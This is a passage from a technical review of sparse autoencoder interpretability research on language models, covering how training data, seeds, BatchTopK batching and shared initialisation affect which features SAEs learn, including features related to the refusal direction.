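A gap of six or seven points is noticeable but not dramatic. The refusal direction brought out a much larger one. An SAE's own version of that direction is the difference between its average reconstructions of the two groups,

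$$\hat{r} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\big)\, v_i$$

where the bars denote averages over the instructions and the offset b cancels in the subtraction. The bracket measures how much more strongly feature i fires on harmful instructions. The researchers ranked the features by the size of this bracket, kept the top few, and fitted new coefficients to bring their sum as close as possible to the true direction. Thirty-two features from the web dictionary did no better than a single feature from the chat dictionary.

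The amount of text doesn't explain this, because another SAE, trained only on the users' side of the conversations (100 million tokens), also reconstructed the direction more faithfully than the web SAE did with four times as much data. The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are rare on the web, although harmful subjects are common enough, so an SAE with 32,768 features gains little by using one to represent them. The closest feature in the web dictionary seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. If they are right, a change of population works partly through quantity, since the Pile has too few examples of harmful instructions. The researchers proposed, but did not test, that a much wider dictionary might find the feature from web text alone.

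They avoided confounding the model with the text by training two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, one for each kind of text, which gave all four combinations of model and text. The SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text, so the text mattered more than the model, at least for this direction.

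The design is balanced but has only one SAE in each cell. The researchers published the work as an interim report and listed this among its limitations, along with the use of one small model. The limitation is fairly serious for the single refusal feature, because features depend on the seed and this one might not have appeared with another. The reconstruction of the whole direction should be less sensitive to the seed because it sums over many features.

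### Checks on other models

Later experiments on Google's Gemma 2 models have tested parts of this result. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an experiment in which SAEs for five layers from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, were trained further on LmSys-Chat-1M. The cosine between the reconstructed and the true refusal direction rose from 0.86 to 0.98. Some of this gain may come from the extra training itself rather than from the conversations, because in four of the five layers the SAEs also became better at preserving the model's predictions on the Pile. Training a second set of SAEs on the same amount of extra web text would have separated the two effects.

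Gemma Scope's original chat SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations on web text formatted as user prompts. In a Google DeepMind progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained new SAEs from scratch on conversations alone, and separately trained the original ones further on conversations. Both methods made harmful requests easier to recognize from SAE features, with no clear difference between the two. Since the SAEs trained from scratch also improved, extra training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even so, further training on conversations closed only about half the gap to a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly, so the SAEs still did not represent harmful intent cleanly.

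Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, replicated the negative half of the Qwen result with a web-text SAE for Gemma-2-2B. They picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model. The best combination of these features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction.

General text also has advantages. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tests GPT-2 small SAEs on words with several meanings. SAEs trained on sentences from the test's own dataset had higher precision, while those trained on a general web collection had higher recall. An SAE trained on specialized text may therefore produce fewer false positives in its field but miss more true cases.

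### The same features, firing at different times

A dictionary that misses the refusal direction may still describe the rest of a chat model quite well. Galichin and colleagues measured this on the base and chat versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features on 2 billion tokens of web text at three depths of each base model, then changed one condition at a time. Switching the test text from web pages to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3, so the text again mattered more than the model. Unexplained variance barely rose in either step for the Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in those models' original training data.

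A base-model SAE might transfer well simply because fine-tuning (the further training that turns a base model into a chat model) barely changes the activations. To check, Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through both versions and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These were typically 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth. On them they computed

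$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

averaging the errors over tokens. A value of 1 would mean that the SAE's reconstruction comes no closer to the chat activation than the base activation does. The values lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so the old dictionary does capture some of what fine-tuning changed.

It does so with different features. Features active in both versions made up between 10% and 50% of those active in at least one. If each version had 100 active features, the two would share between 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features fire, and creates few new ones.

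The overlap figures would be more convincing with a baseline. Galichin and colleagues selected tokens on which the activations differ, and small differences can change which features near the cutoff a TopK rule keeps, so some change in the active features is inevitable. Two equally distant activations from the same model might also share few features. The refusal results show drift more specifically. Of the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model, only 5 were also among the top 64 in the base model.

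If drift is common, a feature that appears only in a chat model's dictionary is not necessarily new to that model. The base model may also have the feature but use it too rarely for an SAE trained on the base model to learn it. Applying one fixed dictionary to both models avoids this problem because each feature keeps its identity, as a gene does in an expression matrix, and only its activation values change.

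### Choosing a feature on one dataset

Even with a fixed dictionary, the feature a researcher chooses to represent a concept also depends on data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied answerability, a model's ability to recognize whether it can answer a question. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 features on two layers of a Gemma 2 chat model. They searched for single features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard set of passages and questions. They then tested the best features on four other datasets, including equations with undefined variables and questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities.

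On SQuAD, the best features were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a linear probe. Heindrich and colleagues report that, across the datasets, features ranged from near chance to better than the probe. On the later layer, several features did well on the equations and a few matched the probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD, but the features did badly on yes/no questions. The probe failed on the celebrity dataset, where some features succeeded. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

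Heindrich and colleagues then searched the earlier layer using each dataset separately. They found that the dictionary already contained good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the SQuAD search had picked different ones. A researcher who fails to find a known feature in a retrained dictionary could likewise blame the SAE when it was the search that failed.

### Text that the model writes itself

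Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspect that SAEs become unstable when they train on text that the model's own training did not cover or that is beyond the model's abilities. Such text might produce accidental patterns in the activations, and SAEs with different seeds would then learn different ones. To avoid this, they had each model generate the SAE training text, about 100 million tokens, from only a start-of-text token. They then trained two TopK SAEs on this text with different seeds and counted the features whose decoder vectors had a one-to-one match of at least 0.7.

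The Pythia models suit this test because they never went through instruction tuning, so collections of instructions and answers should be foreign to them. These are the shares of features that the two seeds had in common:

| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the same model | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Written by the other Pythia model | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 71.4% | 22.3% |
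| Open-Instruct (instructions) | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN (instructions) | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The larger model's results fit the hypothesis well. On the smaller model, only FLAN differs clearly from the model's own text. Alpaca differs from that text by about ten features out of 14,336, which is too small a gap to be meaningful because each figure comes from one pair of seeds.

Web text is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Cho and colleagues compared self-written text with the Pile and FineWeb, two large web collections, on GPT-2, Gemma 2B and three Llama models. The Pile gave more agreement between seeds than self-written text on all five models, and FineWeb did on four. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, agreement was 22.2% with the Pile and 18.4% with the model's own text. Cho and colleagues answer that web text isn't foreign to these models, and that the text the models generated lacked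 variety. Its opening tokens covered only 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary and 21% of GPT-2's.

That seems plausible, but it also weakens the Pythia result. Instruction collections are probably less varied than general text, so their lack of variety could explain the low agreement on FLAN just as well as their foreignness does. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", defined as those that fire on more than a tenth of randomly generated token sequences. Self-written text produced a smaller share of these in five of seven models, all except the two Pythias. The definition is rather broad, because a feature that tracks something present in every sequence, such as position, would count as fake even if the model relies on it.

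Agreement between SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds doesn't show that SAEs trained on different texts would agree. Two SAEs could match closely because their training text is narrow, and both could lack the same features. They would then be pseudoreplicates, like cells from a single mouse.

### From 5 million to 500 million activations

Agreement in these experiments fell to about 10% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where each SAE was trained on 150 million tokens, which may have been too few. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how dictionaries change with the amount of data. For each of three language models, they trained a reference SAE on 500 million activations from FineWeb, then trained others with the same width and settings on random subsets of 5, 25 and 50 million.

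Reconstruction needed little data. Ghosh and colleagues put each reconstruction back into the language model and measured how much of its next-token performance the model kept, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 equals deleting the activations. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average gap to the reference was 0.007 with 5 million activations and 0.002 with 50 million.

The features themselves took much longer to settle. By Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which checks both the encoder and the decoder, the following shares of features matched the reference:

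| Model | Kind of SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

An SAE can therefore reconstruct almost as well as the reference while sharing hardly any of its features. In Liu's arithmetic network, the dictionary also lagged behind the loss during training, and the same lag appears here in full-sized language models.

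The unmatched features often fall just short of the cosine threshold. For BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B at 50 million activations, 18% of the features pass at a threshold of 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. Paulo and Belrose found two separate groups of cosines, but here the cosines are spread out, and it looks as if the features are still moving toward their final positions.

The table doesn't show how far these dictionaries are from finished, because it lacks a comparison between two full runs. Even SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens shared only 42% of their features across seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. Agreement of 29% would be close to the ceiling if two references of 500 million activations agreed on, say, 35% of their features, but not if they agreed on 80%.

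Ghosh and colleagues write that they held the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation once. It is hard to see how both can be true, because in training batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the small runs were also shorter, the results mix the effects of having less data and training for less time.

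The runs may also have begun from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs of features as examples, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. With tens of thousands of features, this would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were independent. One of these pairs has an average cosine below 0.2, and its two features have quite different descriptions. Shared starting weights could also affect a looser measure in the same paper, the share of features for which the encoder and decoder give the same match. For BatchTopK on Gemma, this share is already 67% at 5 million activations. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as counterparts emerging early, but some of those counterparts could be left over from a common starting point.

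### Different samples from one pool

Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they trained an SAE on while holding the number fixed. Besides random sampling, they tried farthest-point sampling, which builds a subset by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already in it. This covers the space more evenly and over-represents unusual activations. SAEs trained on random subsets reconstructed better, though for BatchTopK on Gemma the advantage fell from 0.023 at 5 million activations to 0.005 at 50 million. The farthest-point subsets gave features with better automatic explanations in 79% of the matched comparisons.

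Random and farthest-point sampling draw on the same pool, but only random sampling preserves the population. Activation vectors in the random subsets had the same average length as in the full stream, to within a fraction of a percent. In the farthest-point subsets for Gemma, they were on average 29% longer at 5 million and 19% longer at 50 million. Farthest-point sampling in effect creates a new population, so its results belong with the comparison of web text and conversations and don't show how much two equally good samples would differ.

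Splitting a dataset at random and training one SAE on each half would show how well features reproduce when only the sample changes. In theory the two dictionaries should converge as the halves grow, but only if a single best dictionary exists and training finds it. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem on subsampling requires the same conditions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports such an experiment on text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector. The experiment split a pool of 90 million passages once at random and once by content, with datasets built from Wikipedia on one side and everything else on the other. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features showed a high overlap across different training sets at a threshold of 0.7.

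As a control, the experimenters computed each training set's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. These matched less well than the SAEs did, so the experimenters conclude that the similarity of the data alone does not explain the overlap between the SAEs. The control is weaker than it looks, because when several principal components have nearly equal variance, a tiny change in the data can rotate them freely within the space they span. They may then fail to match even between two halves of the same data.

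Embeddings of whole passages also differ from the token-by-token activations in the seed studies. For token activations, splitting the data randomly and training with several seeds on each half would show how much of the disagreement between laboratories comes from the sample and how much from the starting weights. It would not control for batch composition, because a new sample also changes which activations share a training batch.

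## Training batches: how BatchTopK lets one input affect another's features

In most kinds of SAE, the features active on a token depend only on that token's activation. During BatchTopK training, however, all the activations in a batch share a fixed total number of active features, so a token can gain or lose features because of the other tokens in the batch. This dependence on the batch resembles a genomic batch effect more closely than a change of seed does. It also affects a lot of current work, as *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) lists BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the two state-of-the-art kinds of SAE.

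### Competing for a shared budget

Each input to the encoder is an activation, and a training batch contains n of them. The encoder first computes the strength of every feature on every input. BatchTopK then pools the strengths from the whole batch, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero, whereas TopK applies its limit to each input separately. With BatchTopK, inputs keep k features on average, but some keep more and others fewer.

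Take k = 1, a dictionary of two features and training batches of two inputs, so that two strengths survive in each:

| Training batch | Input | Strengths | After BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Input of interest | (5, 3) | (5, 0) |
| First | Companion | (4, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Second | Input of interest | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| Second | Companion | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

The same input keeps one feature when batched with the strong companion and two when batched with the weak one. TopK with k = 1 would have kept only the feature with activation 5 in both cases.

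BatchTopK shares a budget of active features across a batch because some inputs contain more to represent than others. Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAEs used a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others, with very few on the beginning-of-text token. With the same average number of active features, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK in nearly every setting. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of language-model activations, roughly the number of concepts needed to explain them. They found that it rises steadily with a token's position in the text, which is another reason to let the number of active features vary. But the total budget is fixed, so if a training batch contains mostly late tokens, each of them gets a smaller share than it would in a batch of mostly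 early ones.

### A fixed threshold for use

The same rule can be written as a threshold, as in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A feature with strength a on some input in training batch X ends up with strength

$$z = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \ge \tau(X) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where τ(X) is the smallest strength that survives in that training batch. It is 4 in the first training batch above and 3 in the second. The rule therefore differs between training batches, much as the function f differs between genomic batches.

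This dependence would be a nuisance in a finished SAE, because a sentence could show different features depending on what else a researcher analyzed with it. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace τ(X) after training with a constant θ, the average of τ(X) over a number of training batches. An input's features then no longer depend on the other inputs in its batch. In the example, θ is 3.5, so the input (5, 3) always keeps only its first feature.

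The thresholded form only approximates the training rule, although *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses BatchTopK throughout, calls the two equivalent. In the example, the training rule leaves four active features on four inputs, an average of one per input. The fixed threshold leaves three, because it removes the strength of 3 that the training rule kept in the second batch.

The difference should be much smaller with realistic training batches. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 inputs. Suppose that k is 32 and that the number of activation strengths above a fixed threshold varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 20, which is a guess but fits the range they observed. The total for a random batch then varies by about 20 × √4,096 = 1,280 around an expected 131,072. So only about 1% of the active features would be gained or lost depending on the other inputs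 in the batch, compared with about 8% for batches of 64.

This estimate assumes that inputs are mixed at random. Suppose instead that one kind of text always gives strengths of (5, 3) and another always gives (2, 1), again with k = 1 and two inputs per batch. If each batch contains one input of each kind, the strong input keeps both features and the weak one keeps none. If each batch contains only one kind, every input keeps its stronger feature. The data and the budget are the same in both cases, but training would update different features. With separate batches, θ would again be 3.5, the average of 5 and 2, so the weak inputs would have no active features after training, even though each had one during training.

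Shuffling protects against this. Gerasimov and colleagues keep a store of 262,144 activations and draw 8,192 of them at random for each training step. Activations in a batch still influence one another's features, but shuffling stops that influence from coinciding with the kind of text, much as spreading lean and obese men over all the chips stops chip effects from coinciding with obesity. Shuffling only mixes activations within the store, so a long run of similar documents could still fill it and remove the protection.

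### Learning beside other inputs

The fixed threshold does not undo anything that happened during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument about what goes wrong when k is too small helps show how other inputs in a training batch can affect the vectors an SAE learns.

Suppose that the model has two true features, perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂, and that the SAE has learned both perfectly, with each encoder direction equal to its decoder vector. The input with strengths (5, 3) is then 5f₁ + 3f₂. Now tilt the SAE's first vector slightly toward f₂, so that it becomes (f₁ + εf₂)/√(1 + ε²). If only the first feature survives, the squared error on this input is

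$$\frac{(5\varepsilon - 3)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

which is 9 when ε = 0 and initially falls at a rate of 30 per unit of ε. Training will therefore tilt the vector, because the surviving feature can make up for part of the missing one. If both features survive, the error is

$$\frac{34\,\varepsilon^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

which is lowest at ε = 0, so there is no pull away from the correct direction.

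In the example's first training batch, the input pulls feature 1 toward feature 2, and its companion (4, 1) adds a weaker pull of 8. In the second batch, the same input does not pull feature 1 toward feature 2, and the companion (2, 1) has no active features to adjust. An input's companions can therefore determine whether it pulls a correct feature in the wrong direction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this for TopK SAEs with perpendicular true features. If some inputs contain more than k of these features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the average error. They do not consider how the other inputs in a batch affect the result. With large, well-shuffled training batches, that effect should mostly average out over thousands of steps, leaving the average pull from the choice of k.

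### When k is wrong

Setting the average number of active features too low can make a BatchTopK SAE mix true features together. In their smallest experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from five true features, two of which were active on average, and made one feature tend to fire with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 2 active features recovered all five. When they lowered the average to 1.8 and started the SAE at the correct solution, training mixed some of the shared feature into each of the other four. When the shared feature instead tended not to fire with the others, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of it.

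A larger experiment had 50 true features, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active features mixed nearly all of the true features together, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers who judge SAEs by reconstruction at a given sparsity would choose the wrong dictionary here. With 18 active features, the SAE mixed some features but learned many correctly.

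The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used two indirect measures to estimate how many features should be active per token. One is the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder vectors, which should rise when many features absorb the same extra component. The other is how well simple classifiers perform using only a few features. Both measures gave an estimate of about 200 on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, while most of the public SAEs they surveyed had fewer than 100. Bussmann and colleagues used between 16 and 64 on Gemma's twelfth layer, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would recommend 200 to 250. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that the cosine measure is better for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one.

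There may be no single right number of active features for BatchTopK, because all features share one threshold. At an average of 750 active features on the same layer, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some features had become purer while others had become more mixed. They suspect that the threshold was too high for some features and too low for others. JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, produced much better classifiers than BatchTopK when many features were active. BatchTopK's threshold also receives no gradient, so training cannot adjust it directly. The shared-threshold explanation seems plausible, but the evidence for it is the shape of a histogram and a comparison of two methods that also differ in other ways.

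In the seed studies, TopK dictionaries agreed more when k was small, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the most mixing at small k. The correlations that cause the mixing are in the data, so dictionaries trained with different seeds might all learn the same mixtures. Choosing k to maximize agreement could therefore produce features that are reproducible but wrong. This is a conjecture, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not match features across seeds.

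### Composition, size and order

Two training runs on the same activations can differ in which activations share a training batch (composition), how many activations each training batch contains (size), and the sequence in which the training batches are processed (order). Measuring the effect of any one of these requires varying it alone and starting every run from the same weights. No published experiment appears to have done this for any of the three.

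The closest evidence on whether batch composition affects reproducibility is a comparison of TopK and BatchTopK by Gerasimov and colleagues. Regrouping the inputs to a ReLU or TopK SAE changes which errors are averaged in a training step, but not which features are active on an input. In BatchTopK, inputs also compete for active features. The two methods were about equally reproducible on GPT-2's seventh layer with k = 64. For BatchTopK, 9.7% of features were unstable and 52.3% were stable, compared with 9.8% and 52.2% for TopK. If competition between inputs made dictionaries less reproducible, one might expect BatchTopK to have done worse. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that seed dependence comes mainly from the hard limit on active features, whether it applies to each token or to a whole training batch.

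That is a fair conclusion about starting weights. But all their runs drew activations in the same random order, so each input was always batched with the same others, and the comparison could not have revealed an effect of changing the grouping. Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of random and farthest-point subsets doesn't isolate that effect either, because the subsets contain different activations as well as different groupings.

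Size varies a good deal between studies:

| Study | Inputs per training batch | Steps to process a billion inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | 2,048 | 488,000 |
| Bussmann and colleagues | 4,096 | 244,000 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 8,192 | 122,000 |
| Lim and colleagues | 32,768 | 31,000 |

The last column shows why the effect of batch size is hard to isolate. Larger training batches mean fewer weight updates if the amount of data is fixed, or more data if the number of updates is fixed, which also changes the dictionary. A study of batch size would need both comparisons and would probably have to retune the learning rate.

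Training batch size can also affect which features are treated as dead. Gerasimov and colleagues mark a feature as dead after it has been silent for more than 20 training batches in a row, and an extra loss term then trains it to reconstruct what the active features missed. A rare feature that fires on one input in 100,000 has about a 19% chance of staying silent for 20 batches in a row with 8,192 inputs per batch, and about a 66% chance with 2,048. With smaller training batches, the same rule will therefore mark rare but working features as dead more often, and the extra loss will push them toward something else. This applies to TopK as well as BatchTopK, and it would mostly affect rare features, which are already among the least reproducible.

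The order of training batches may also matter, since there is some evidence that early training steps have lasting effects. In the experiment with 50 true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the sparsity limit during training. The SAE still learned the right features when the limit fell from 20 to the correct value of 11, but many features stayed wrong when it rose from 2 to 11. An unusual run of early batches might have a similar effect, although this experiment didn't vary batch order.

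Most seed studies train every run on the same batches in the same order, which probably makes their dictionaries more alike. Each training batch is a small sample of the data, so its gradient contains sampling error. Two runs that see the same batches at the same steps share much of this error and may drift in the same direction, just as sequencing runs in one batch share that batch's shift. Lim and colleagues think this helps explain why the average cosine between a feature and its best match was as high as 0.75 to 0.80 in their four models. They did not test whether the features still match when the order differs between runs.

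Work on archetypal SAEs, which build their decoder vectors from fixed reference points, comes closest to testing the effect of the order of the training data. Those runs used different orders and started with identical decoder vectors. However, Brzozowski and Chung point out that the initial encoder weights also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

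## Layers: dictionaries that shared a starting seed

SAEs for two layers of a model are trained on different activations, so their dictionaries should differ somewhat. They should also have a good deal in common, because each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and that output stays there until a later layer cancels it. A feature at layer 12 may therefore still exist at layer 13. One of the main attempts to measure how often this happens used dictionaries that all started from the same random seed, which makes its results hard to interpret.

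### Matching neighbouring layers

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and listed the matching of features across adjacent layers as an open problem. Two months later, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, proposed a method for it. They took the residual-stream dictionaries of the 2-billion-parameter model, which have 16,384 features at each of 26 layers. For neighbouring layers A and B, they looked for the one-to-one pairing π that minimizes

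$$\sum_i \lVert v_i^{A} - v_{\pi(i)}^{B} \rVert^2$$

For unit vectors, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so this is Hungarian matching on cosine similarity. They also included the encoder directions, but the decoder vectors alone worked about as well.

Their main addition was a step called folding. For each feature in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, folding multiplies the decoder vector by the firing threshold θ and divides the encoder direction by θ, so that every threshold becomes 1. A feature with a threshold of 2 and a strength of 6 then has a strength of 3 and a decoder vector twice as long, and it adds the same amount to the reconstruction as before. The squared distance between two folded decoder vectors is

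$$\theta_A^2 + \theta_B^2 - 2\,\theta_A\theta_B\cos(v^A, v^B)$$

The first two terms have the same total under any pairing, so the algorithm now maximizes the sum of the cosines, each weighted by both thresholds. This favors pairs that fire at a similar scale. Activation vectors grow longer with depth, and the thresholds grow with them.

Balagansky and colleagues tested the pairs by having a language model judge from the published descriptions whether the two features meant the same thing. Very few pairs matched in the first layers, and the share that did began to rise only after layer 10. From there on, similarity declined gradually with the distance between layers but remained substantial for about five layers.

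They also tried skipping a layer. They encoded the activation at one layer, assigned each feature's strength to its matching feature in the next layer, and decoded with the next layer's dictionary. Beyond layer 10, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse. But reconstructing the earlier layer's activation with that layer's own dictionary and passing that on worked at least as well, so the result mostly shows that a single late layer changes the activations very little.

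### One seed for the whole collection

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that DeepMind's interpretability team had told them privately that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They concluded that the positive results were "likely dependent on this hyperparameter choice". They made this objection in one sentence of their related-work section and kept it in the version they published in 2026.

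SAEs with the same shape and seed normally start with the same weights, and the dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues compared all have the same shape. Lieberum and colleagues started each decoder from random unit vectors and each encoder from a copy of the decoder. They also rescaled every layer's activations to the same average size. Feature 500 at layer 12 and feature 500 at layer 13 would therefore have started as the same vector and then trained on activations that were already quite similar.

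A shared seed could lead to matches in two ways. First, a feature that almost never fires might stay near its starting point at both layers, and its match would then not be evidence about Gemma. Second, features that are in use could match because both runs started from the same place. Suppose both layers contain the plane from the seed experiments, where any three evenly spaced vectors do equally well. With different seeds, the two layers might learn sets of vectors that don't match, but from a common start they would probably learn the same three. Those vectors would match only because of the shared start, even though the plane itself does persist from one layer to the next.

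It is unclear how many of the matches this could explain. In both cases, the matched features would usually keep their original index. Balagansky and colleagues tried pairing each feature with the one that has the same index at the next layer, and the error was high, so most features evidently don't keep their index. But the average error could be high even if a sizable minority did. Counting the matched pairs that share an index would be more informative. Two unrelated dictionaries of any size should have about one such pair on average, so even fifty would be clear evidence of the shared seed. The weights are public and the count would take little compute, but nobody appears to have published it.

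The early layers are also evidence against a large effect from the shared seed. Their dictionaries shared it too, but the features still didn't match, so a common seed is not enough to produce matches. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor matching mainly to uneven sparsity, since the dictionaries for the first five layers average from 59 to 141 active features per token. Uneven sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because matches were also poor between layers 5 and 9, where the average stays between 68 and 73.

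Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of the same width on the same Gemma model with different seeds. At layer 12, 56% of the features were stable and 1.3% were unstable. A feature that appears with nearly every seed doesn't need a shared seed to appear again at the next layer. The shared seed probably inflated the matches in Gemma Scope but seems unlikely to have produced most of them. This argument is indirect, because TopK dictionaries and Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries differ in how much they depend on the seed.

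### The control that would decide

A direct test requires several seeds at each of two neighbouring layers. The invented figures below show the share of features with a match under two possible outcomes:

| Comparison | Start matters little | Start matters a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer, different seeds | 65% | 65% |
| Neighbouring layers, same seed | 60% | 60% |
| Neighbouring layers, different seeds | 57% | 25% |

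The difference between the second and third rows measures the effect of sharing a starting seed, and the difference between the first and third measures the effect of moving to another layer. Balagansky and colleagues could observe only the second row, which is the same in both outcomes.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of their experiment with different seeds or a reply to the objection. The closest work is an experiment on GPT-2 by Gerasimov and colleagues, including Balagansky and Gavrilov. They trained 21 SAEs with different seeds at every layer, then checked which features had a counterpart at the next layer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Stable features were much more likely to have a counterpart than unstable ones.

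The paper doesn't state whether the two dictionaries in each comparison had the same seed, but in either case the result suggests that many matches between layers are real, at least for GPT-2 and TopK. If the seeds differed, a shared starting point can't explain the matches. If the seeds were the same, the shared starting point should have helped the unstable features most, because the seed determines which directions they take, yet those features matched less often.

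Part of the control may now be possible without new training. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models, including extra seeds at four depths of each model for one combination of width and sparsity. In the smallest model, those layers are three or four apart, within the five-layer range where Balagansky and colleagues still found similar features. In the largest, they are nine to fifteen apart, which is probably too far. McDougall and colleagues list matching across adjacent layers as an open problem.

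### Tracing where a feature comes from

Later work follows individual features rather than matching whole dictionaries. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, start from a feature in the residual stream and look for the most similar feature in each of three places: the residual stream one layer earlier, the output of the current layer's MLP, and the output of its attention block. A close match only in the earlier residual stream suggests that the layer passed the feature along, while a close match only in the MLP or attention output suggests that the layer created it.

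They applied this to Gemma 2 2B and checked on four datasets whether a feature and its supposed predecessors fired together. The features' origins were often unclear in layers 0 to 5, and the pattern was fairly steady from layer 6 to layer 15. After layer 15, more and more features came from the previous layer, and the MLPs contributed fewer new ones after layer 18. Because most of the dictionaries again came from Gemma Scope, these results do not independently confirm the earlier matches.

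Laptev and colleagues also tested the links by removing a predecessor from the activation and checking whether the later feature stopped firing. Removing the most similar predecessor stopped it much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar.

This is good evidence that the later feature depends on that direction, but it doesn't answer the objection about the seed. The residual stream carries a vector forward, so removing it at one layer also lowers the activation of any feature that detects it at the next. In the plane example, removing one of the three vectors at layer 12 would stop its counterpart at layer 13 from activating, even if most other seeds would have led to different vectors at both layers.

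The seed may also have affected a smaller finding, that few features seemed to come from attention. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs take vectors of a different length than the residual stream's, so Laptev and colleagues trained their own. These presumably started from different weights, whereas the MLP and residual-stream dictionaries shared DeepMind's seed. If a shared seed makes matches easier to find, attention would look less important than it is. They suspect that the way they trained these SAEs could be responsible, though they saw a somewhat similar pattern in dictionaries for a Llama model.

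McDougall and colleagues built crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct several layers with one dictionary. They first tried combining features from the single-layer dictionaries. Features from different layers often represented more or less the same concept, so the researchers skipped any that closely resembled ones they had already chosen. During training, the crosscoder's decoder vectors moved away from their starting values but stayed fairly similar to them. The researchers take this as a sign that single-layer features are close to what a crosscoder needs to learn. It could also mean that the starting values were already good enough that training changed them little. Crosscoders that reached the same features from random starts would be stronger evidence for the researchers' interpretation.

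### Agreement between seeds at different depths

Seed dependence also varies with the layer. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds on Pythia-160M was nearly constant across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last layer. On GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, SAEs on MLP outputs agreed more across seeds than SAEs on the residual stream, but this wasn't true of Pythia.

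Gerasimov and colleagues give figures for three models, all from residual-stream TopK SAEs with 16,384 features:

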